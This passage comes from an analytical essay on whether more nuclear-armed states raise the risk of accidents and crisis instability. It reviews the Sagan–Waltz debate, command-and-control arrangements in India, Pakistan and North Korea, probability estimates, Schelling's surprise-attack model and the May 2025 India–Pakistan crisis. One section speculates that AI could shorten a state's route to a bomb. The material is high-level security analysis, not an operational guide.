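Governments act on such estimates even though nobody can check them. In 2022 American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent under a condition that sources describe differently. Bunn says it was a Ukrainian threat to Crimea, while the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Carnegie quotes, says it was the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently led Washington to begin a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. Russia pulled its troops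 out of Kherson that November before Ukraine could surround them, so the estimate was never tested.

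## Whether additional nuclear-armed states would have more accidents

If every nuclear-armed state runs some risk of an accident, each new one adds to the total risk. Premise 3 matters only if the added risk is large, which depends on how well new nuclear-armed states handle their weapons compared with the established powers.

Political scientists have argued about this since 1981, when Kenneth Waltz suggested that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. Scott Sagan became his best-known opponent. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, explains that both sides accept the same three tests: whether rivals refrain from preventive attacks on a new arsenal, whether the new forces could survive an attack, and whether their owners can avoid accidental and unauthorized use. Only the third test concerns premise 3.

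### Sagan's case that new arsenals are accident-prone

Sagan found that organizational routines and interests in the American nuclear forces could defeat the government's wish for safety, and he argues that the same is true of new nuclear states. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. Somebody altered the evidence during the later investigation. On 28 October 1962, a radar operator ran a test tape on a live system, and NORAD received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. In 1979, a simulated attack again reached NORAD's live displays.

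In *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a published debate with Waltz, Sagan gives several reasons to expect even more trouble in new nuclear states.

- **Immature design.** Poor states may be unable to afford good safety devices. UN inspectors who studied Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War considered it so unstable that one said he would not want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk.
- **Secrecy.** A hidden program has few outsiders to question its safety. It also can't conduct full-scale tests, which help designers make weapons safer. South African engineers concluded that their country's first, untested device could not meet the safety standards they were drafting.
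- **Weak civilian control.** Where the army runs the country or might overthrow its leaders, officers may owe promotion to loyalty more than competence.
- **Short distances.** In the bomber era, Washington and Moscow had hours to check a warning. They had about 30 minutes in the 1960s and less than ten once missile submarines patrolled off their coasts in the 1970s. Neighbors such as India and Pakistan start with only minutes.
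- **Delegation.** A leader who fears sudden death may let subordinates fire without further orders.
- **Unrest.** In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometers across China. He knew the risk but thought the weapons program needed a public success to protect it from radicals.

Sagan's evidence on delegation comes from Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. In the 1991 war, Saddam Hussein authorized senior security officers to fire them at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. On 28 January, American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. If Iraqi officers had made the same mistake about an explosion in Baghdad, they would have had the authority to fire. That would be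 inadvertent escalation rather than an accident, but Sagan treats the two together because the same organizations would be at fault.

Sagan's examples vary in strength. Iraq never finished its bomb, and the South African engineers recognized the problem with theirs, as a careful organization should. Sagan acknowledged that no new nuclear state had suffered a catastrophic accident, but said this was probably "the lull before the storm." More than twenty years later, there is no public record of one.

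### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear command must ensure that the weapons always fire on the leader's order and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma. Keeping the warheads in a guarded vault, for example, prevents a rogue officer from firing them but may also prevent a loyal officer from firing them in time.

Narang (2020) argues that the useful question is when a government removes its controls on nuclear weapons, since every government has to hand them over to its forces before they can be fired. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), classify states by when this happens. Under delegative control, the forces can physically launch the weapons even in peacetime. Under conditional control, they gain that ability early in a crisis, and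 under assertive control, only late in one. Code locks help a government wait longer before handing over the weapons, though Narang notes that they can only delay unauthorized use, not rule it out.

The newest nuclear states do not have the loosest controls over their weapons. Arceneaux and Feaver classify Britain as delegative because its submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from London. They classify India, China and South Africa (which gave up its weapons by 1991) as assertive. They suggest that Britain's system persists partly because its armed forces resisted locks and partly out of habit. Britain relies on the discipline of its navy, and the same system could be much more dangerous in a country where officers stage coups.

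### Why small arsenals may be safer

Waltz replies to Sagan that new nuclear states have the strongest possible reason to be careful, since a warhead that accidentally hit another country could bring retaliation. He points out that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all kept control of their weapons in the early years, when their forces were crude and their relations were at their worst. He sees no reason why newcomers should do worse, because any state able to build a bomb must also have capable scientists and engineers who can look after it.

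Jordan Seng adds in *Less Is More* (1997) that a small arsenal is easier to control. A state with a few dozen weapons needs few people to guard them, so its leaders can choose loyal people and supervise them closely. It can protect the weapons by hiding them instead of keeping them ready to fire within minutes, which gives it less reason to delegate authority to use them or to send them out on patrol. The American bombers that crashed at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule were carrying nuclear weapons because the United States wanted a large force ready for immediate use.

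South Africa came close to Seng's ideal. It stored each of its six bombs in two halves in separate vaults. To assemble one, the president had to send orders to two ministers, who passed codes down parallel chains of command. A mechanical lock also blocked detonation.

In *Proliferation Pessimism and Emerging Nuclear Powers* (1996–97), David Karl argued that China, India and Pakistan had not copied the superpowers' huge arsenals and quick-launch procedures, so American accidents were a poor guide to what would happen there. His evidence was good for its time, but when he wrote, India and Pakistan had not yet carried out their 1998 tests and had hardly begun to deploy nuclear forces.

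Latecomers can also borrow safety methods. The history of American accidents is largely public, so a new nuclear state can learn the danger of flying armed bombers around the clock from that record rather than from its own crashes. According to Arceneaux and Feaver, China either developed its own devices for preventing unauthorized use or got them with Russian help. But Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in another chapter of the same book, argue that governments are generally bad at learning from experience and may draw dangerous lessons as easily as safe ones. Their argument is mainly about how states behave toward rivals, and engineering lessons are probably easier to adopt than political ones.

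The reply about incentives is the weakest, because the United States had strong incentives to prevent accidents and still kept hydrogen bombs in the air for years. Seng's argument is harder to answer because it doesn't require officials to be unusually wise. Keeping bombs in a vault prevents accidents in flight. But his argument applies only while the arsenal is small, well hidden and not being moved.

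### India, Pakistan and North Korea

The table summarizes what Arceneaux and Feaver report about the three newest nuclear powers. The information on North Korea is thin.

| State | Peacetime custody | Locks | When the forces can launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Civilian agencies traditionally held the warhead parts, apart from the missiles | Codes, probably on all weapons | Late in a crisis |
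| Pakistan | The military holds partly disassembled warheads, apart from the missiles | Codes, which technical teams can probably bypass | Early in a crisis |
| North Korea | A committee of the ruling party holds the warheads | None known | Probably early in a crisis |

In peacetime all three have behaved much as Seng and Karl would expect, centralizing control and keeping most or all of their warheads off their missiles. None is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorized launch.

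The organizations themselves give less reason for confidence. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, describes a visit by India's defense secretary to a missile factory that January. The plant manager accidentally touched the start button of a small antitank missile on display, and it flew through the official in charge of quality control, killing him. The missile had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but somebody had left its circuits connected for a demonstration to a senior visitor. Sagan also reports that the chairman of India's nuclear regulator lost his post after identifying safety problems at power reactors, and that the head of the main weapons research center appointed the board that was supposed to monitor the center.

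In 2001 neither India nor Pakistan had a personnel reliability program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons for drug use, mental illness and other problems. The American program removed 2.5 to 5 percent of previously approved staff each year, so an unscreened force of 2,000 might include 50 to 100 people whom the American program would have removed. Pakistan has since introduced its own program, which supports Waltz's view that new nuclear states improve with time.

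The greatest danger may come when weapons leave storage. Pakistan's conditional system is safest in peacetime, but in a crisis its forces would have to quickly assemble warheads, move them by road and fit them to missiles. Indian officers believed that Pakistan took the first steps toward a nuclear alert during the 1999 war in Kargil. An accident during a crisis could also look like an attack. In 1988, when neither country had nuclear forces in the field, an ammunition depot near Rawalpindi blew up and some Pakistani decision-makers feared that India had struck.

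The practice of storing warheads separately from missiles may also be ending. SIPRI lists 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first Indian warheads it has put in that category, according to Outlook Business' *India's nuclear arsenal expands, 12 warheads deployed for first time* (2026). National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) adds that China appears to have made a similar change. These are outside estimates, but they fit what India has been buying. Some of its newer missiles come in sealed canisters with the warhead already fitted, and a submarine on patrol has to carry complete weapons. Narang's paper on nuclear command, control and communications, *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, observes that a state may control different parts of its force in different ways. India could therefore keep tight control of its land-based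 warheads while its submarine crews have complete weapons on board.

North Korea has gone further, at least in its statements. Its state media said in 2016 that nuclear weapons must be "on standby so as to be fired any moment." A law of September 2022 requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. Nobody outside the country knows what procedures implement that law. If the procedures let officers fire when they lose contact with Kim Jong Un, a broken cable could lead to a nuclear launch even if no one had attacked.

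Arceneaux and Feaver conclude that the optimists have been right about the outcome so far, since none of the new nuclear states' weapons has gone off by accident or without authorization. They also conclude that the pessimists correctly predicted that some of these states would plan to hand weapons to their field commanders early in a crisis.

### What three more states would add

Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, called the debate an unfair fight in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. The arithmetic of rare events shows why. If each state has the same chance p of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion in a year, and no state or year affects another, the chance of at least one in n state-years is:

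1 − (1 − p)^n

A state-year is one state having nuclear weapons for one year. The count below starts with each state's first test, except for four states where the first usable weapon is a better starting point. The dates for Israel, India and Pakistan are approximate.

| State | Counted from | State-years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 |
| Russia (with the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 77 |
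| United Kingdom | 1952 | 74 |
| France | 1960 | 66 |
| China | 1964 | 62 |
| Israel | 1967 | 59 |
| South Africa | 1979, until 1991 | 12 |
| India | 1988 | 38 |
| Pakistan | 1990 | 36 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 |
| Total | | 525 |

Counting India from its 1974 test would raise the total to 539, and counting Pakistan from its 1998 tests would lower it to 517, so the choice of dates makes little difference. With no such explosion in 525 state-years, the 95 percent upper bound on p is 3/525, or 0.57 percent.

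Over the next 20 years the existing nine states will accumulate 180 state-years. Three more states, armed from the start, would add 60.

| Annual risk per state | Nine states | Twelve states | The three new states alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57% | 64% | 75% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 21% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The figures are the chance of at least one explosion in 20 years. In the middle row, three new states raise that chance by about 5 percentage points. The historical record is consistent with all three rows, so it can't show whether the added risk would be large or tiny. In each row, though, the nine existing nuclear-armed states account for most of the risk.

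### Why the risks are neither equal nor independent

The calculation treats North Korea in 2006, which had a few untested or barely tested devices, the same as the United States in 1961, which had thousands of bombs, some of them aboard planes in flight. Three new states with 50 warheads each would add a third to the number of nuclear-armed states but only 1.5 percent to the world's 9,745 usable warheads, so they would add much less risk if risk depended on the number of warheads. Neither measure is right by itself, because a state with ten badly designed bombs might be more dangerous than one with 200 good ones, and moving a weapon is riskier than storing it.

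*Rethinking Command and Control* (2015), a study of regional nuclear powers, argues that insecurity comes from how a state deploys its weapons, not from proliferation itself. That is too strong, since a state without nuclear weapons can't deploy them badly, but deployment is the more useful variable. Suppose each of the nine existing nuclear-armed states has a 0.1 percent risk of an explosion each year, and three more states acquire weapons. If Seng is right and the new states each have a tenth of that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 20 years rises from 16 to 17 percent. If Sagan is right and they each have five times the risk, it rises to 38 percent. The total therefore depends much more on which of them is right than on the number of new states.

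The risks are also not independent. India and Pakistan would probably take their weapons out of storage in the same crisis, so their most dangerous weeks would coincide. If each state's own risk stays the same, this overlap makes at least one accident less likely but several together more likely. If two states each have a 10 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is 19 percent when the risks are independent and 10 percent when the accidents can only happen together.

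The formula also leaves out how a new arsenal can change the risk in existing ones. If an Iranian bomb led Israel to keep more of its weapons ready, the risk of an accident in Israel would rise too. An accident might lower the risk in other countries by frightening their governments into improving safety, much as the Thule crash led the United States to end its airborne alert.

### If AI shortens the route to a bomb

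Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or a rapid one, and he considered it unlikely that they would spread faster than their new owners could adjust. That assumption becomes less secure if AI speeds up weaponization. A state that gets the bomb in one year instead of three has two fewer years to train guards, write procedures, build storage sites and decide who may give orders.

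AI could also leave the program with fewer people able to spot an unsafe design. A small team that relies on a model for work that once took dozens of specialists will have fewer experienced engineers to notice that a weapon might go off in a fire. It may also have less of the tacit knowledge that people gain from years of mistakes.

Even a short period of higher risk after states acquire nuclear weapons could matter. Suppose three new states each have a 0.5 percent annual risk of an explosion for their first five years and 0.1 percent for the next fifteen. Their combined chance of at least one explosion in 20 years would be 11 percent, compared with 6 percent if they were as safe as the other nuclear-armed states from the start.

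All this is inference, because no state has yet built nuclear weapons faster with AI's help. The history of earlier programs supports it only weakly, because organizations don't become safer with time unless they work at it. The worst American bomber accidents happened between 1961 and 1968, when the United States had had nuclear weapons for at least 16 years. It had plenty of experience by then, but it had also built a huge force and put part of it on constant alert.

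The concern applies mainly to a state that already has fissile material and decides to build quickly. A state without fissile material can prepare during the years it spends producing it. The state building quickly could also use AI for safety, for example to simulate how a warhead would behave in a crash or to draft handling rules from published accident reports. The simulations would be hard to trust without test data, and a government in a hurry might not wait for the results.

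### Whether to share safety technology

If new arsenals are dangerous mainly because their owners lack experience, the established powers could offer to help. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the Sagan–Waltz debate, finds it odd that Sagan objects more to how states manage nuclear weapons than to their having them. The reviewer argues that if good management could solve the problem, Sagan would have conceded Waltz's main point. But Sagan doesn't believe that management can fully solve it, and he expects organizational problems to hinder offers of help too. For example, military leaders in a new nuclear state may refuse to discuss their weapons in detail for fear of revealing weaknesses.

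Before September 2001, the United States refused to help Pakistan make its nuclear weapons safer, because officials thought this would reward Pakistan for its nuclear tests and suggest to other countries that the United States wasn't serious about nonproliferation. After the attacks of 11 September, the risk that terrorists might steal a weapon seemed more urgent. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistani secrecy made it hard for American officials to check the results.

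The fear that safety assistance would reward proliferation seems exaggerated. A government that accepts sanctions and the risk of air strikes to get nuclear weapons is unlikely to be motivated by the prospect of help with fences and training. Sagan's other objection is more serious. Help that makes weapons safer to handle may persuade a government that it can safely keep them assembled and ready to fire. Pakistan might then have more warheads on the road, even though each one would be safer.

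He therefore recommends helping only with secure storage, transport and maintenance, and excluding anything that would make it easier to fit warheads to missiles or move complete weapons. Code locks don't fit clearly into either category, because they make theft and unauthorized use harder but may also encourage leaders to send weapons into the field earlier. Helping with warhead design also raises a legal problem, because the NPT forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping any other state make nuclear weapons. Guards, vaults and staff screening avoid most of these problems and are useful to a state that keeps its warheads in storage, but they would help North Korea much less if it keeps its weapons ready to fire.

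## How additional nuclear-armed states affect crisis stability

Premise 4 is about crisis stability, which depends on how much pressure states feel to strike first once a confrontation is under way. It is easily confused with general deterrence, which keeps states from fighting at all, and with arms race stability, in which neither side sees much need for more or better weapons to keep up with the other.

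Two rivals can have one kind of stability without the others. In the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood finds some arms race stability between India and Pakistan, because both build their arsenals predictably, but he thinks deterrence between them is unstable.

Crisis stability can make conventional war more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a strong temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Leaders who think any fighting could turn nuclear have good reason to avoid fighting. When both sides feel sure that nobody will use nuclear weapons, they may feel freer to fight small wars, an effect strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Evidence that nuclear-armed states seldom go to war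 therefore doesn't show that their crises are stable.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked how two governments that both prefer peace could end up attacking each other. He compared them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet downstairs at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

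In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), each side chooses between attacking and waiting. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both, so two governments that trust each other to see this will wait. But suppose A believes there is a probability p that B will attack anyway, through a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. A's expected payoffs are:

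attack: 0.5 × (1 − p)

wait: 1 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p = 1 − 1.5p

If p, the chance that B will attack, is 20 percent, attacking is worth 0.4 to A and waiting is worth 0.7, so A waits. If p is 60 percent, attacking is worth 0.2 and waiting only 0.1, so A attacks even though it never wanted a war. The threshold is 1 − h, where h is the payoff from a successful surprise attack and −h is the payoff from suffering one. In this example h is 0.5, so the threshold is 50 percent. If h were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. If h were only 0.1, because most of B's weapons would survive, it would rise to 90 percent.

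Schelling found that two perfectly calculating players don't gradually increase each other's fear, as he had expected. Both wait until either side passes a tipping point, and then both attack. He found a gradual spiral only after he added nervousness or imperfect warning systems. A worried government may sensibly tell its officers to react to weaker signals. This makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to react less readily, but neither could check that the other was complying, because compliance would depend on how officers behaved in an emergency. Schelling also showed that a state can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its rival, or by paying to improve the rival's warning system.

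### Waltz's argument for small arsenals

Kenneth Waltz thought that even a few survivable weapons would make a new nuclear state's rivals cautious. Before striking, an attacker would have to be confident of destroying all of them, because a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. Small forces are easy to hide or move. Waltz also believed that leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge their chances of winning, but that they would easily see that losing a capital to a nuclear strike would outweigh almost any gain.

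If a state has ten weapons and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, which rises to 64 percent with 20 weapons. Few governments would accept that risk of retaliation over a border dispute. In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) sides with Waltz, finding the logic of nuclear deterrence a more convincing explanation of the 1999 war between India and Pakistan than the pessimists' account.

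The same figures are much less comforting to the owner of the ten weapons, who has a 60 percent chance of losing them all if attacked. If that government comes to believe an attack is likely, it may fire first or let local commanders fire on their own judgment. Even if the attacker is already deterred, as Waltz could reply, the owner has to know that to feel safe. Acton observes in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that states tend to be pessimistic about whether their own nuclear forces would survive and optimistic about whether their adversaries' would. These beliefs make attackers cautious, as Waltz expected, but they also make the owners of small arsenals nervous.

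Assuming that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently also overstates the chance that some of a new nuclear state's weapons would survive an attack. If its first ten weapons are in two vaults, an attacker who learns where the vaults are may destroy all ten. Moving the weapons out in a crisis would protect them, but a rival watching by satellite could interpret the move as preparation to launch. The Hudson Institute quotes an older warning that when both sides are vulnerable to a first strike, even a minor crisis or accident may set off the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

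A new arsenal probably becomes less dangerous to crisis stability as it grows from a few weapons in known places into a force that can survive an attack. Building such a force takes years, and AI-assisted tracking of mobile missiles could make it take longer.

### From 36 pairs to 66

Every new nuclear-armed state forms a pair with each existing one, so the number of pairs among n states is:

n(n − 1) / 2

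If three more states joined the nine that now have nuclear weapons, the number of nuclear-armed states would rise by a third, but the number of pairs among them would rise by 83 percent, from 36 to 66. If every pair were equally likely to have a nuclear crisis, the expected number of crises would also rise by 83 percent.

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but most of these pairs are not rivals. France and the United Kingdom are allies, for example, and a nuclear crisis between Israel and India is very unlikely. Acton describes the most important nuclear rivalries as involving five states. The United States, Russia and China all deter one another, and India faces both China and Pakistan. These states form five rival pairs, though the rivalry between Russia and China is mostly dormant. Russia's rivalries with the United Kingdom and France, and North Korea's with the United States,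 bring the total to eight.

If Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea were the three new states, they would add 30 pairs of nuclear-armed states. Perhaps four of these would be serious rivalries: Iran's with Israel, the United States and Saudi Arabia, and South Korea's with North Korea. The number of rival pairs would rise from eight to twelve, a large increase but much smaller than the increase in total pairs. Three countries without nuclear-armed enemies would also add 30 pairs, but hardly any rivalries.

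### What changes when more than two states are involved

Counting pairs of rivals leaves out how one rivalry can affect another. Schelling describes two armed watchmen in the same dark building, each of whom may mistake the other for a burglar and shoot. They would be safer if both were slower to shoot, but the possibility of a real burglar makes that harder to accept. Similarly, Washington and Moscow could each find it harder to lower their alert levels if they also had to worry about a third state's missiles.

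A crisis between two states can also draw in their allies. If North and South Korea both had nuclear weapons, American and perhaps Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether to get involved, and both Koreas would have to guess what those leaders would do. But outsiders may also calm a crisis, as the United States has done repeatedly in South Asia.

More nuclear-armed states could also make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. The political scientist Arthur Lee Burns studied "catalytic war," in which a third party deliberately provokes a war between two others through an act that is hard to trace to it. During the Cold War, American officers who saw a missile rise from the Atlantic would have had one obvious suspect. If more countries send nuclear-armed submarines to sea, officers might have several. Scientists could probably trace a bomb's origin from its debris, but that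 could take days or weeks. A state with secure forces can wait that long, but one that expects to lose its weapons in the next attack may not be able to. No government is known to have tried to start a nuclear war between two others, so this concern is hypothetical.

Weapons aimed at one rival can alarm another, a problem Acton calls a "trilemma." India wants long-range missiles mainly to deter China, but they still add to its rivalry with Pakistan. The Free Press Journal's *India Expands Nuclear Arsenal to 190 Warheads* (2026) reports that SIPRI also sees Indian planning turning toward China without leaving Pakistan behind. Acton thinks Israel and Pakistan could deter each other by accident, because the missiles Israel needs to reach all of Iran, and those Pakistan needs to reach all of India, might also bring the two countries within range of each other. In December 2016, Pakistan's defense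 minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by tweeting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

American missile defense has had a similar effect. Washington long presented it as protection against North Korea and Iran, but Russia and China feared that it would eventually stop their own missiles. *A Nuclear World Transformed* describes how President Putin justified new weapons in 2018 by warning that American defenses could make Russia's nuclear forces worthless. The following year President Trump said the aim was to destroy any missile launched at the United States from anywhere.

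Most of these effects concern arms race stability. They affect crisis stability directly only when the new weapons threaten a second-strike capability. If India builds more missiles that can reach Beijing and protects them well, a Chinese first strike doesn't become more attractive. Defenses that might stop the few missiles left after a first strike could make striking first more attractive.

### Statistical studies of nuclear-armed states in conflict

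Researchers have tried to test Waltz's argument by comparing conflicts with and without nuclear-armed participants. Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, used records from the International Crisis Behavior project to compare the severity of violence in each crisis with the number of nuclear-armed states involved. After controlling for other factors, including conventional strength, they found that crises with nuclear-armed participants were more likely to end without violence, and that war became less likely as the number of such participants rose. They warned against concluding that adding nuclear-armed states to a crisis could prevent war, and noted that their results did not cover other dangers of proliferation.

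Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, examined pairs of states and reported that those in which only one side had nuclear weapons were more prone to both war and lesser military disputes. When both sides had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell sharply, but the two states seemed to take more risks in minor disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2013) reports that earlier work by Rauchhaus implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller reran his analysis and found that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. With methods they considered more suitable, two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war than two states without nuclear weapons. Nor were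 they more likely to have minor clashes, once Bell and Miller accounted for how often the same two countries had fought before getting the weapons.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one side was nuclear-armed. They think this is because new nuclear powers take an interest in more places and start disputes with countries they have not fought before. They wrote that, on this evidence, a nuclear-armed Iran would be more likely to clash with new opponents in the region than to fight Israel or Saudi Arabia more often.

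*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a 2023 reanalysis, also questions that result, because Bell and Miller included every pair of states, many of which have no reason to fight, and pooled very different pairs in one calculation. With other methods, the emboldening effect became much less reliable, while the evidence for deterrence was robust. The disagreement is largely about which states make a fair comparison for India and Pakistan. Comparing them with a pair that has little reason to fight, such as Bolivia and Nepal, would make nuclear weapons look like a cause of conflict, even though India and Pakistan had fought three wars before either openly tested one.

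Two other studies examine effects that a count of wars can miss. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, compared states by how long they had had nuclear weapons. New nuclear states and their opponents were both more likely to respond to each other's military challenges with force or threats. This pattern reversed as the nuclear states gained experience. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, included indirect conflicts, in which states fight through others, and found that these were significantly more likely between pairs of nuclear-armed states.

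Horowitz's finding fits the idea that the early years are the most dangerous, since a new arsenal is also likely to be the most vulnerable. But some of the change over time may reflect when states acquired their weapons rather than their experience with them. The United States and the Soviet Union acquired theirs at the start of the Cold War, so their first years as nuclear powers coincided with some of its worst crises.

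### Selection effects and small samples

States tend to seek nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies, so a nuclear-armed state may have many disputes even if the weapons reduce the number. Crises are also a selected group. If nuclear weapons deter the most dangerous challenges, the crises that still occur will be less serious. Challengers may also have picked these disputes because they expected them to stay limited. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) adjusted for two possible selection effects in crises from 1945 to 2000 and still found that opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violence, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

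No adjustment can make up for the shortage of cases. The eight rival pairs counted above have about 435 pair-years between them, using the same starting dates as the earlier count of state-years. They fought only one war by the usual threshold of 1,000 combatant deaths, at Kargil in 1999. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable rivals without nuclear weapons would fight one war per 100 pair-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the eight pairs would have been expected to fight about 4.4 wars, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 7 percent. Statisticians usually call a result significant only when that chance is below 5 percent, so this result would not be significant even if nuclear weapons had prevented three quarters of the wars.

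In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins et al. met the same difficulty when they studied who wins nuclear crises. Whether the side with more weapons did better depended heavily on how researchers classified a few cases. The ability to retaliate after an attack was more consistently linked to success, but the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions even about this link from so little data.

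Taken together, the studies moderately support the view that nuclear-armed states avoid large wars with each other. They provide very little evidence about crisis stability, because no nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear first strike on another. If two governments came within an hour of launching and then stepped back, the crisis would count as a peaceful success in such data.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

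On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India also suspended the treaty that governs how the two countries share the Indus rivers. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, some of them deep in Pakistan's Punjab province. Afterwards it told Pakistan's military that it had deliberately avoided military targets and would stop unless Pakistan escalated.

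Pakistan had already shot down Indian aircraft. It claimed six, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds evidence for up to four. Over the next three nights both sides attacked with drones and missiles. On 10 May, after Pakistan said it had hit 26 Indian targets, India struck airfields across Pakistan. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon. Fewer than 200 people had died, but for the first time India had used cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan had fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles at India.

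The least disputed claim about nuclear sites is that India hit bases with some nuclear role, which SIPRI considers likely. One was Nur Khan, an air base near the headquarters of the division that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a New York Times report that this strike particularly worried American officials. India may have wanted only to damage an air base, but Pakistani officers could have seen the strike as the start of an attack on their nuclear command.

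The War Zone's *Claims Swirl As India And Pakistan Assess Results Of Latest Conflict* (2025) describes unconfirmed reports that India used penetrating weapons on Kirana Hills, where, according to Indian accounts, Pakistan stores nuclear warheads underground. India's director general of air operations denied bombing the site, though India did hit the neighboring air base at Sargodha. The IAEA said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). That makes serious damage to stored warheads unlikely, but a bomb could hit a tunnel entrance without releasing any radiation. No public evidence establishes that India attacked Kirana Hills.

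False reports during the India-Pakistan conflict could have been dangerous even if India never attacked a nuclear-related site. According to ThePrint, SIPRI's Matt Korda said that strikes on such sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* reports that some of the false stories used AI-generated material and that mainstream news channels in both countries broadcast invented victories. India's army chief later said that Pakistan's director general of military operations had raised no nuclear threat.

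Sood also finds almost no nuclear signaling on either side. The main exception was a report that Pakistan was about to convene the authority that decides on nuclear use, but the country's defense minister said on 10 May that no such meeting had taken place. The absence of threats makes it unlikely that either government was close to using nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show how Pakistan would have reacted to a few more strikes like the one on Nur Khan.

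The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan came closer to Schelling's problem. According to Sood, Indian officials told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief told the American national security adviser that India had moved its nuclear weapons first. Pompeo wrote that his staff needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Both governments may have exaggerated to get Washington's attention. If their fears were real, the United States stopped a spiral of fear that the two governments could not easily have stopped themselves.

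The United States was slower to act in 2025. Vice President Vance said on 8 May that the war was none of America's business, but called Prime Minister Modi the next day to warn of a dramatic escalation. India still insists that it agreed the ceasefire directly with Pakistan. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) calls the reliance on outsiders "outsourcing escalation control." The Stimson Center's paper gives more credit to the two governments, which both tried to limit the fighting. It also notes that each sometimes saw escalation in responses the other probably meant to be proportionate.

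Waltz's supporters can fairly point out that neither country tried to seize territory and that the fighting ended in four days. But the violence has grown from one crisis to the next despite the fear of nuclear war. India sent soldiers across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, and hit major air bases in 2025. Modi has since said that India will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war and will not give in to "nuclear blackmail." If both sides conclude from each crisis that they can safely go a little further, their past restraint is a poor guide to how they will act in the next one.

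A disputed border alone does not always produce this pattern. Sood notes that neither India nor China has used nuclear rhetoric since their deadly border clashes in 2020. Both say they will not use nuclear weapons first, and neither sees the remote territory as vital to its survival. Pakistan, by contrast, relies on the threat of first use to make up for weaker conventional forces.

### Preventive attacks on nuclear programs

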